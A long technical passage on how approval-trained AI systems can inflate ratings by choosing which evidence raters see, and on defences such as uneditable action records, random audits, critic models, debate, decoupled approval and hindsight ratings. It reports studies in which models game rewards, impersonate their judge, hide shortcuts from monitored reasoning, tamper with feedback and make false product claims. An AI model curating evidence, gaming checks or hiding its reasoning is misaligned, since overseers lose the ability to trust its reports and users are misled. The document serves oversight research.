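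*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the results honestly. The judge knows all of this and still convicts 60% of defendants.

The same numbers apply to ratings. Suppose 30 of every 100 outputs from an assistant are sound, and an evaluator approves an output if they are at least 50% confident that it is sound. With no further evidence, they are 30% confident in each output and approve none. If they had a perfect test for soundness, they would approve the 30 sound outputs.

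Now the assistant picks the test. It chooses one that all 30 sound outputs pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and it reports every result truthfully. The evaluator knows these pass rates, so they infer that a passing output has an even chance of being sound, which is just enough for approval. They approve the 60 outputs that pass and reject the other 40, all of which are unsound.

Only the assistant benefits from this. The evaluator would have been right about 70 outputs by rejecting everything. With the test, they are right about 30 of the outputs they approve and all 40 they reject, which is also 70.

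The figure of 3/7 is the most lenient the assistant can make the test and still win approval, because passing more unsound outputs would push the evaluator's confidence below 50%, and they would stop approving anything. In general, if a share p of outputs is sound and the evaluator requires confidence t, the assistant can win approval for a share p/t of its outputs, up to a maximum of 100%. A stricter evaluator leaves less room for unsound outputs to be approved.

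| Confidence required | Unsound outputs that pass | Outputs approved | Approved outputs that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 14% | 40% | 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 33% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |

A duty to disclose results does not solve the problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that US prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, but a prosecutor who controls the investigation can avoid producing such evidence. They also consider a version in which the sender sees the result privately and may hide it, but can't send false messages. The outcomes are the same, provided the receiver knows which test the sender chose. So however sceptical an evaluator is about missing results, they can still approve 60 outputs.

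The model's strongest assumption is that the sender cannot distort or conceal the test result once it is known. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic for drug trials, because researchers have to register the design before enrolling anyone. A coding assistant that writes, runs and reports on its own tests has much more freedom. But that freedom doesn't help it against an evaluator who reasons perfectly, because no other way of communicating would give the sender more than this one does. The 60% is therefore an upper limit for such an evaluator, given these starting beliefs and this standard.

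Real raters can do worse, mainly because they don't know how the assistant picks its tests. A rater who thinks the test catches nine out of ten unsound outputs will be about 81% confident in any output that passes, and will approve it. If all 100 outputs pass, the rater approves all of them.

#### Can language models learn to do this?

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) built a training environment based on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory. One language model tried to persuade another to support a claim. Its reward was how far the listener moved on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, regardless of whether the claim was true.

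Over three rounds of conversation, a small model shifted its listener by 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. It hardly moved the listener in a single message, with or without training. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with no special training for the task, shifted its listener by 1.27 points over three rounds. The small model also became more persuasive with two kinds of listener it hadn't trained against, so it had learned more than the quirks of one kind of listener.

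This shows that a reward for agreement can make a model more persuasive. It's weaker evidence that the model learned to select information as the theory describes, because it could write anything. The listeners were also language models, although 45 people reviewed transcripts and found that one listener's positions shifted in reasonable directions.

### Ask for confidence as well as a verdict

The evaluator who approves 60 outputs has 50% confidence in each of them and none in the other 40. Their average confidence is 30%, which is also the share of outputs that are sound. The two always match for someone who updates their beliefs correctly and knows how the evidence was chosen, so evidence that makes them more confident in some outputs has to make them less confident in others.

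The inflation comes from turning confidence into a yes or no. An output with 50% confidence counts as a full approval, and the assistant loses nothing when confidence in an already rejected output drops from 30% to zero. If the developer rewarded the confidence itself, the assistant would average 30% however it chose the tests, and could raise that average only by producing sound work more often.

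Rating scales with several points fall in between. Suppose an evaluator has five options, worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and rounds their confidence to the nearest one, with ties going up. The assistant can arrange the evidence so that the evaluator is 37.5% confident in 70% of outputs and 12.5% confident in the rest. These round up to 50 and 25, so the average rating is 42.5. The next table compares this with other scales, still assuming 30% of outputs are sound.

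| Rating format | Average if the evaluator sees everything | Highest average through selection |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 30 | 60 |
| Five points | 30 | 42.5 |
| Eleven points (0, 10, 20 and so on) | 30 | 35 |
| Exact confidence | 30 | 30 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become very small when the receiver can choose among many actions, and these figures are consistent with that.

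A developer can easily lose the benefit of a finer scale later. Wen and colleagues counted any confidence above 50% as approval, which suits a test of accuracy but would bring the inflation back if used as a reward. Comparisons can cause the same problem if raters always pick the answer that looks better, even when the difference is tiny. If they choose as the logistic formula assumes, a tiny difference splits their choices almost evenly, and the reward model can learn from that split.

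A rater who clicks "70%" may not be right 70% of the time. A confidence scale also doesn't help when raters don't know how the evidence was chosen, because their average confidence can be far too high. The scale is still useful for auditing. When an assistant exploits an approval threshold as well as it can, raters' confidence in the approved outputs is right at the threshold. If most approvals come with confidence barely above 50%, the developer should find out who chose the evidence.

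### When selection helps

Somebody has to choose what a busy person reads, and a good selection can be better than showing them everything. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to decide when a person should see advice from another AI. For each case, the system estimates how much the advice would reduce the person's chance of error. It shows the advice only if the estimated reduction is positive and large enough to justify using part of a limited budget.

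They tested it on decisions people had already made, with and without advice, about whether emails were fraudulent and what blurry images showed. On the emails, advice lowered average accuracy from about 79% to 76%, but choosing when to show it raised accuracy to about 81%. On the images, accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% with it and 86% with the best selection. Showing advice on the hardest cases worked less well on the emails, because advice doesn't necessarily help with a hard case.

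The gains over full disclosure are small, especially for images, and they come from recombining old decisions. Giacchetta and colleagues recruited 545 people for two new studies, but these compared their system with letting people request advice, not with always showing it. The system did better on images (80% against 77%) and about the same on emails, perhaps partly because people followed email advice less often when the system supplied it than when they had asked for it.

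An assistant may serve a user better by hiding information, even when it fully shares the user's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks a computer for the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but the user doesn't. If the assistant can only remove versions from the list, its best option is to remove the incompatible ones, so that any version the user picks will work.

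Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as an action that gives the user less information than another action with the same effect on the world. A shortened list counts as interference when judged by itself. But a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the short list than from the full one, because the short list contains only compatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do. The assistant also doesn't need to hide versions if it can tell the user which ones work, though they add that reading and understanding a message takes effort in practice.

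The assistant could easily improve such a list by heading it "4 of 10 versions shown; the other 6 are incompatible with your software". The user would then know how the assistant chose the versions and could ask for the rest.

#### What is the selector rewarded for?

The prosecutor benefits from a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the system built by Giacchetta and colleagues does well only if the person gets the right answer. Both control what someone sees, so an auditor who looked for withheld information would find it in both cases. It is more useful to check how showing the full facts affects the selector's reward when those facts would rightly lead the evaluator to reject the work. Showing them lowers the reward of an assistant trained on approval but raises the reward of a selector trained on correct verdicts.

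A developer can act on this by rewarding the model that writes summaries for raters when the raters' verdicts match gold labels, rather than when the raters approve. The developer needs gold labels only for the tasks used to train the summariser.

A good reward does not make every kind of selection acceptable. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, an assistant is trying to learn whether its user prefers computers optimised for graphics chips or for ordinary processors. Both machines the user is choosing between are optimised for ordinary processors, so the assistant makes one look optimised for graphics chips and observes which the user picks. It does this to help the user, because it will later have to make similar choices for them, but it is lying about the machines. It would not need to lie if the user could tell it their preference.

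Human error gives a well-meaning assistant another reason to hide things. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, where the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7 points and the worse one is worth nothing. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, as the logistic formula implies, the user averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The user does worse with the manual because they pick the wrong setting 27% of the time when they learn that the better one is worth only 1 point.

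That advantage is tiny, but the same reasoning can justify hiding much more. In a simulation with five products, when the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of them, which amounts to making the choice for the person. The doctor in the *Montgomery* case reasoned similarly when she did not tell her patient about a risk, for the patient's own good. An assistant that underestimates how well its user chooses will hide too much, even if its goals match the user's exactly. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only lowered the simulated person's average result.

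### What agents know and leave out

Agents also leave things out when nobody has rewarded them for it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated shop and airline. In one conversation, a customer wants to cancel a garden hose that is part of a larger order, but the shop's system can only cancel whole orders. One version of the agent explains this, and the customer decides to keep the order. Another version, which has to write private notes before each step, asks the customer to confirm the cancellation without ever mentioning the rule, and the customer confirms.

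Li and colleagues compared 214 failed conversations with successful ones about the same tasks. The failed ones most often lacked corrections of customers' mistaken beliefs (about the status of an order, for example) and rules about what customers could do. They least often lacked lists of options.

To test whether the omissions caused the failures, the researchers went back to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed the database. They rewrote the agent's message to include the missing facts and let the conversation continue. This corrected 11.7% of the first changes that had been wrong. Making the message longer without adding the facts corrected 6.1%, and adding material from the agent's private notes corrected 6.5%.

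The effect on the final result was much smaller. About 20% of the failed conversations now succeeded, compared with 19% when the message was only longer, so most of the recoveries probably came from running the conversation again. Instructing agents to tell customers relevant facts before asking them to decide worked better. Among agents that had to write private notes, this raised the success rate from 52.3% to 57.6% for GPT-4o and from 59.2% to 62.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Newer models have since overtaken both, and another language model played the customers. The study also doesn't measure how often agents omit things overall, because it included only tasks that had gone wrong at least once.

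Careless omissions weaken unravelling. If agents often leave out facts for no particular reason, a missing fact may be harmless, and raters have less reason to assume the worst. This makes it harder to catch a model that has learned to leave out only what would lower its approval.

Developers are unlikely to notice the difference with the tests they have. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, examined 50 benchmarks related to deception by language models. All 50 test whether models state falsehoods, but only 18% test omission, which the paper defines as failing to provide relevant true information. Three touch on true but misleading statements, which the paper calls pragmatic distortion and which closely match paltering, but none makes them its main focus.

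One of those three is ELEPHANT, the sycophancy test that Yang and colleagues used, which does not cover the shop assistant's kind of paltering.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of writing such tests. Testing for omission requires specifying what the model should have mentioned, and testing for paltering requires judging what a listener would infer. Liang and colleagues found that even people struggle to make that second judgement. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a parallel version to existing factual benchmarks that checks whether the model reports all the relevant facts and presents them fairly. They also warn that a model that deceives strategically might rely on true but misleading statements because these are the hardest to catch and penalise. This is a conjecture, but penalising only false statements would not discourage that kind of deception.

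The auditor's list of material facts for the survival test already specifies what the model should have mentioned in a particular task. The auditor can check which of those facts were in the model's context and which reached the user. Li and colleagues counted a piece of information as disclosed only if they could point to the exact words that conveyed it.

The auditor can then tell carelessness from curation by comparing how often the model omits favourable and unfavourable facts. If the facts are equally important, a careless model should omit both kinds about equally often, while a model that has learned to select will pass on the favourable facts and omit the unfavourable ones. Even before training on approval, the shop assistant passed on good news about a product more reliably than bad news, by 26 percentage points. Training widened the gap to 72 points, although in most cases where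 the assistant failed to pass on the bad news, it had replaced it with a false claim.

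## Give evaluators information the model did not choose

An auditor can identify what an assistant omitted only if the missing facts exist outside its answer. They may be in a log the assistant can't edit, or they may emerge from a slower second review, replies to an evaluator's questions, or another model's objections. These sources differ mainly in who controls their contents, but also in cost and in how they fail.

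| Source | Who controls its contents | Cost | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete action record | The system that runs the model's commands | Cheap to keep, expensive to read | The fact is there but nobody finds it |
| Random audit | Whoever draws the sample | High for each output | Too few cases, or reviewers who are fooled too |
| Evaluator's questions | The evaluator picks the topic, the model writes the reply | The evaluator's time | The evaluator doesn't know what to ask |
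| Critique by another model | The critic | One more model run, plus checking | The critic misses flaws or invents them |
| Debate between models | Two opposed debaters | Several model runs, plus reading | The better rhetoric wins |

If the model chooses what evaluators see, more information from it doesn't help. Even when it writes fifty pages about its own work, it chooses what to include.

### Keep a record the model cannot edit

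A complete action record contains every command an agent ran, every file it changed, every reply it got from other software, and the instructions and documents it started with. For the CUDA installation, the record would show the full command, including the part that discards error messages. For the simulated shop, it would include the product details that the customer never saw.

Such a record is easy to keep, but a rater with ten minutes can't read 9,000 lines of it. It is more useful as raw material for auditors, critics and simple programs. A program can flag every instruction that discards errors and every test the assistant switched off, without anyone reading the rest. The record also covers only what happened, so if the assistant never ran the security tests, it contains no results for them. For personal advice, it may be little more than the conversation.

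Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can store that as well. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to check another OpenAI model during training for reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. GPT-4o did much better with access to the reasoning than with only the actions and outputs. But the model being trained writes the reasoning, unlike the rest of the record, so the reasoning is independent only as long as training gives that model no incentive to change it.

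### Audit a random sample

Suppose evaluators have approved 1,000 outputs. An auditor picks 100 of them at random, and evaluators judge these again with the full record and enough time to read it. They withdraw 27 approvals. About 27% of all the approvals would therefore probably fail the survival test, in which an approval has to hold up once the evaluator has taken in the material facts. The usual margin of error for a sample like this is

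1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percentage points. So somewhere between 180 and 360 of the 1,000 approvals would probably fail. Halving the margin would take 400 full reviews.

Some of the 27 withdrawals may have nothing to do with the record, because people sometimes change their minds when they judge the same work twice. To estimate how many, the auditor can ask evaluators to rejudge another 100 random outputs with only the original evidence. If they withdraw 8 of those approvals, about 19 of the 27 withdrawals were due to the record.

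The 27% also differs from the false positive rate, which can't be estimated without a sample of rejected outputs as well. Suppose evaluators had rejected another 500 outputs, and an audit suggests that 400 of these are wrong. If every withdrawn approval was for wrong work, 270 of the approved outputs are wrong too, so the false positive rate is 270/670, or about 40%.

#### Why the sample has to be random

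Suppose 200 of the approved outputs are long, and 75% of their approvals would fail. The other 800 are short, and 15% of theirs would fail, so the overall failure rate is 27%. An auditor who checks only short outputs to save time will find a rate of about 15%, and one who checks only long outputs to look for problems will find about 75%. An auditor who checks 50 of each will find about 45%, but can correct this by giving the short ones four times the weight, since there are four times as many. This correction doesn't work if the model picked the cases or users raised them as complaints, because nobody knows how likely each output was to be included.

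The auditor should also draw the sample after the model has finished the work. If the model can tell beforehand which outputs will get a full review, training can teach it to be careful only with those.

If the results of audits feed back into training, they also change what pays. Suppose hiding a failure gains g points when nobody audits the output and loses L points when an audit exposes it. If audits reach a share q of outputs, hiding pays unless

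L > g × (1 − q) / q

If reviewers audit one output in ten, the penalty for a hidden failure has to be more than nine times the gain from hiding it. If they catch only half of the hidden failures they audit, it has to be more than 19 times the gain. A penalty that large would also fall on sound work that a reviewer wrongly fails, so improving reviews may be safer than increasing penalties.

### Split the budget between full and quick reviews

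If a full review costs $50, the audit of 100 outputs cost $5,000. For the same money, the auditor could quickly check all 1,000 outputs at $1 each and do 80 full reviews.

Suppose the quick check flags 240 outputs. The auditor draws 25 of these at random for full review, and evaluators withdraw 21 approvals, or 84%. The auditor also draws 55 of the 760 unflagged outputs, and evaluators withdraw 5, or 9%. The overall estimate is 0.24 × 84% + 0.76 × 9%, which is again about 27%. The margin of error is about 7 points instead of 9, even with fewer full reviews. The developer also knows which 240 approvals are most suspect.

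The quick check alone would have given 24%, with no way to tell how far off that was. The full reviews of unflagged outputs reveal the check's mistakes, but they are the reviews a developer short of money will be most tempted to drop. If the check were unrelated to real failures, the margin would be about 10 points, slightly worse than without it.

The same choice comes up when the labels are for training. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on classification tasks with a limited budget that could buy many unreliable labels or fewer good ones. Quantity mattered more in some conditions and quality in others. In conditions between these, a mixture gave higher accuracy for the same budget than either kind alone. A developer who suspects curation should probably lean further towards quality, because the errors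 in curated ratings don't cancel out.

### Let the evaluator ask questions

An evaluator who can question the model can choose the subject, but the model still writes the answers, and this seems to undo most of the benefit.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, along with access to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants went straight to questioning it, and the others first read its arguments for both answers. Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people checked the model's answers through their own online research and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

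Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment whose results had been more encouraging about conversation with a model. On factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits a simpler explanation of the earlier success, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. It doesn't show that follow-up questions do harm, since people may ask more of them when they find a question hard.

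Asking the assistant for evidence probably helps an evaluator more than asking for assurance. If the evaluator asks "Is CUDA working?", the assistant can just write "yes". If the evaluator instead asks it to run a small CUDA program and reads the output in the system's own record, the assistant has much less control over what the evaluator sees. The evaluator still has to think of the question, though.

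### Get a critique from another model

A critic is a model that reads a piece of work and writes down what is wrong with it. Critics help raters because checking a specific objection is usually easier than finding a flaw unaided. A rater who would never reach line 4,000 of a log can check it in seconds once a critique cites it.

In the founding experiment in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI showed evaluators a model's critiques alongside summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the evaluators found about 50% more flaws than they did without the critiques. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models' work is harder to criticise, although these models also write better critiques. Later work extended the method to computer programs. Critiques can include made-up problems, so someone has to check them.

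*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy could agree or disagree. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with those the judge gave after hearing only the solver. The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally.

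| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Where the critic helped, it cut the false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly affected how often judges rejected correct work. Letting the two sides reply to each other did not measurably improve the results, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer exchanges.

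Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked solutions far less often once they had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test both conditions cheaply before paying for critiques.

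The critic may well fail the first of these. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of proposed machine learning experiments that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick out the flawed design, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. Real work is harder to criticise because there is no copy without the flaw to compare it with.

Like an AI judge, a critic is little use if it sees only the clean CUDA log. It should get the complete action record rather than parts chosen by the model it is reviewing.

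### Have two models debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Each debater gains by exposing what the other has left out. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honest argument the best way to win.

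Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, like a seller who can withhold evidence but not fake it. The improvement came from having a second debater with the opposite interest.

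Experiments with text gave more mixed results. In 2022, short debates about long reading passages failed to make human judges more accurate. Later studies found gains when the debaters could quote a passage that the judge couldn't see, and smaller or inconsistent gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This pattern is fairly encouraging for curated approval, because the problem there is that the evaluator hasn't seen something. For example, when the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained quoted lines that made the Belphins sound like aliens, an opponent could have quoted the lines that show they are robots.

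#### Results with people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest tests of debate with human judges so far, with 507 participants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, about unfamiliar technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims over three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with the wrong general idea of the topic.

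Judges picked the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. For a separate group of judges, a single model argued for one of the claims, true or false, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise is statistically significant, but it overstates how well debate works. The judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so anything that unsettled their opinions would have brought them closer to 50%. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, which gives the final 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That result is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% scored by the group with a single adviser.

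Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups of judges voted after the debate, with more confident judges getting more weight. Discussing the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. Of all the judges who read debates, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could train on the confident verdicts and send the rest for full review.

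AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a developer can't assume that a form of debate that helps human judges will also help the models that replace them.

#### Rhetoric that works for either side

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can outweigh substance in a debate. They used detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit, another accused an innocent suspect, and 369 people who hadn't read the story each judged one debate. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches, to add jargon, padding or logical fallacies, or to emphasize information that came early.

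The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the study doesn't show which of them works.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might move people less. But training would filter rhetoric in much the same way, since the model would try many styles and training would reinforce those that win.

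### What happens when training rewards the source

Elasky and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues tested debaters and critics that were ordinary models following instructions. Once a developer trains such models on whether they persuade the judge, their arguments and critiques can become curated in the same way as the original answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, observed this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdict as the reward. They withheld the correct answers from both models and used them to check the judge's verdicts. In ordinary training, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments.

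In the other version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training and 77.3% in training on the correct answers, and it didn't collapse afterwards. Avoiding the collapse matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

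The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and rarely did late in training. It pointed out real gaps, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped with the weaker judge but made no difference with the stronger one.

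One could instead reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, as with a summariser trained on gold labels. Kenton and colleagues tried this and found that the critic learned slowly. It could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree.

#### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

Written reasoning can lose its value as evidence even if nobody means to train it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, describes a small training run, separate from any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) drew attention to the figures in a post on the forum LessWrong. Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning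 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

This could badly mislead an auditor. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it admitted fell from about 89 to about 80. An auditor who counted admissions would report a 10% improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would report 61%, even though shortcuts had risen by about a quarter. This calculation treats the signs in the solutions as an exact count, which they aren't, but the direction is clear enough.

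*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough, because models can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them when only their answers earn rewards. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that training a model before reinforcement learning to admit when a hint has influenced it cut the rate of undetected shortcuts afterwards from 88% to 6%. They tested this on planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, which are much easier for a model to report than a slightly flattering choice of evidence.

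To check whether a source still works, a developer therefore needs a second source that is not used in training. The simplest is a random audit whose results go only into a report. If some audits are used in training, the developer can keep a separate set, with different reviewers, only for measurement.

### Rate one action and take another

A model can also raise its ratings by interfering with the system that collects them. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this. At each step, the model draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator rates the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely.

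Suppose an assistant can either do its task, which the evaluator rates 5, or run a command that adds 10 to whatever rating the system records next, which the evaluator rates 1. In ordinary training, doing the task earns 5 and tampering earns 1 + 10 = 11, so the assistant learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an assistant that tampers half the time adds an average of 5 points to every rating, whichever action the evaluator is rating. The task then averages 5 + 5 = 10 and tampering averages 1 + 5 = 6. The true difference of 4 points remains, so training favours the task.

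Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The system stored each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

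The last 6% is presumably accidental, since that agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, from switching to approval of single actions, which gives the agent no incentive to set up later chances to tamper. The approval came from a program with accurate information about which actions were good, so the experiment leaves out human error.

The method assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions by the same amount. A misleading answer breaks this assumption because it affects only its own rating. Suppose an assistant can either report that CUDA isn't working or falsely write "CUDA is installed and working." Even if it sends the user the honest report, a rater asked to judge the false one believes it and gives it 9, compared with 5 for the honest report. Training then makes the false report more likely, just as if the assistant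 had sent it.

Decoupling might help more with the clean log problem. If a rater judges the proposal "install CUDA and discard any error messages" before anyone runs it, the rater can see that instruction and can't be misled by a clean log, because none exists yet. But the rater has to understand what the command does and judge it without knowing whether the installation will work.

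## Choose when to ask for the rating

A developer can ask for a rating before anyone acts on a model's output, immediately afterwards, or once the results are known. A rater who judges a command before it runs has to predict its effects. A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation about buying a television is also predicting, because they haven't used the television yet.

One weakness of the shopper's prediction is that most of what they know about the television came from the assistant, so the assistant's answers affect both what they buy and how well they expect it to turn out.

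### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues, who built the simulated shop, define two ways of valuing a conversation:

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as one in which the television has the right screen, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the utility the user can expect in that world, given what they will now do. The foresight value uses the user's own beliefs as the probabilities b, while the hindsight value uses probabilities P from a separate world model, a system that predicts outcomes from its own information w.

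The user's state of mind affects U in both formulas, and it should, because good advice works by changing what people do. But in the foresight value it also affects the probabilities, which lets a false promise raise the rating.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its listing doesn't specify the resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. The assistant trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

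Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 point and an unsuitable one −1 point, and each customer is 95% sure they bought a suitable one. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for both, and the customer who chose B also thinks they saved $428. If the world model estimates that one in five televisions with a listing like B's has 8K, the hindsight value of choosing B is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while that of choosing C is 1.

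### Simulating the outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it lets people suffer the effects of bad advice to collect a rating. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcomes instead. The user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, the world model simulates what follows, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating. Training then proceeds as usual. In the shop, the large language model that played the customers and raters also served as the world model.

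After training on immediate ratings, the small model Llama-2-7b gave customers an average utility of −0.71. Hindsight training raised this to 0.18, even though the evaluator learned only whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. This is still far below the 1 point a customer gets from the cheapest suitable product. Hindsight training also did better in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

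The argument for the method assumes that the simulated outcome is independent of what the assistant told the user. If the world model's instructions included the conversation, it might simulate a television with 8K based on the false claim about option B, and the false promise would earn a good rating again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the instructions, though they must still include what the user decided to buy.

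If this condition holds, the simulation can be fairly inaccurate and still be useful. Suppose it gets the television wrong one time in five, regardless of what the assistant said. A suitable purchase then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an unsuitable one scores −0.6. The difference falls from 2 points to 1.2, but honest advice still earns the higher average score. When the assistant's own small model ran the simulation, average utility after training was 0.12, only slightly lower than with the large model.

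Independence prevents the assistant from causing errors in the simulation, but not from exploiting errors already there. If the world model wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K, training will reward the assistant for steering customers to that brand. So a developer should check the simulation separately for each kind of decision a user might make, since high overall accuracy could hide such an error.

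### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

In their study of 200 human shoppers, Liang and colleagues also tested whether people's opinions would change once they knew the outcome. After the shoppers rated the assistant, buyers learned whether the product had the required feature. Participants then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The study used this choice to measure regret.

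| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

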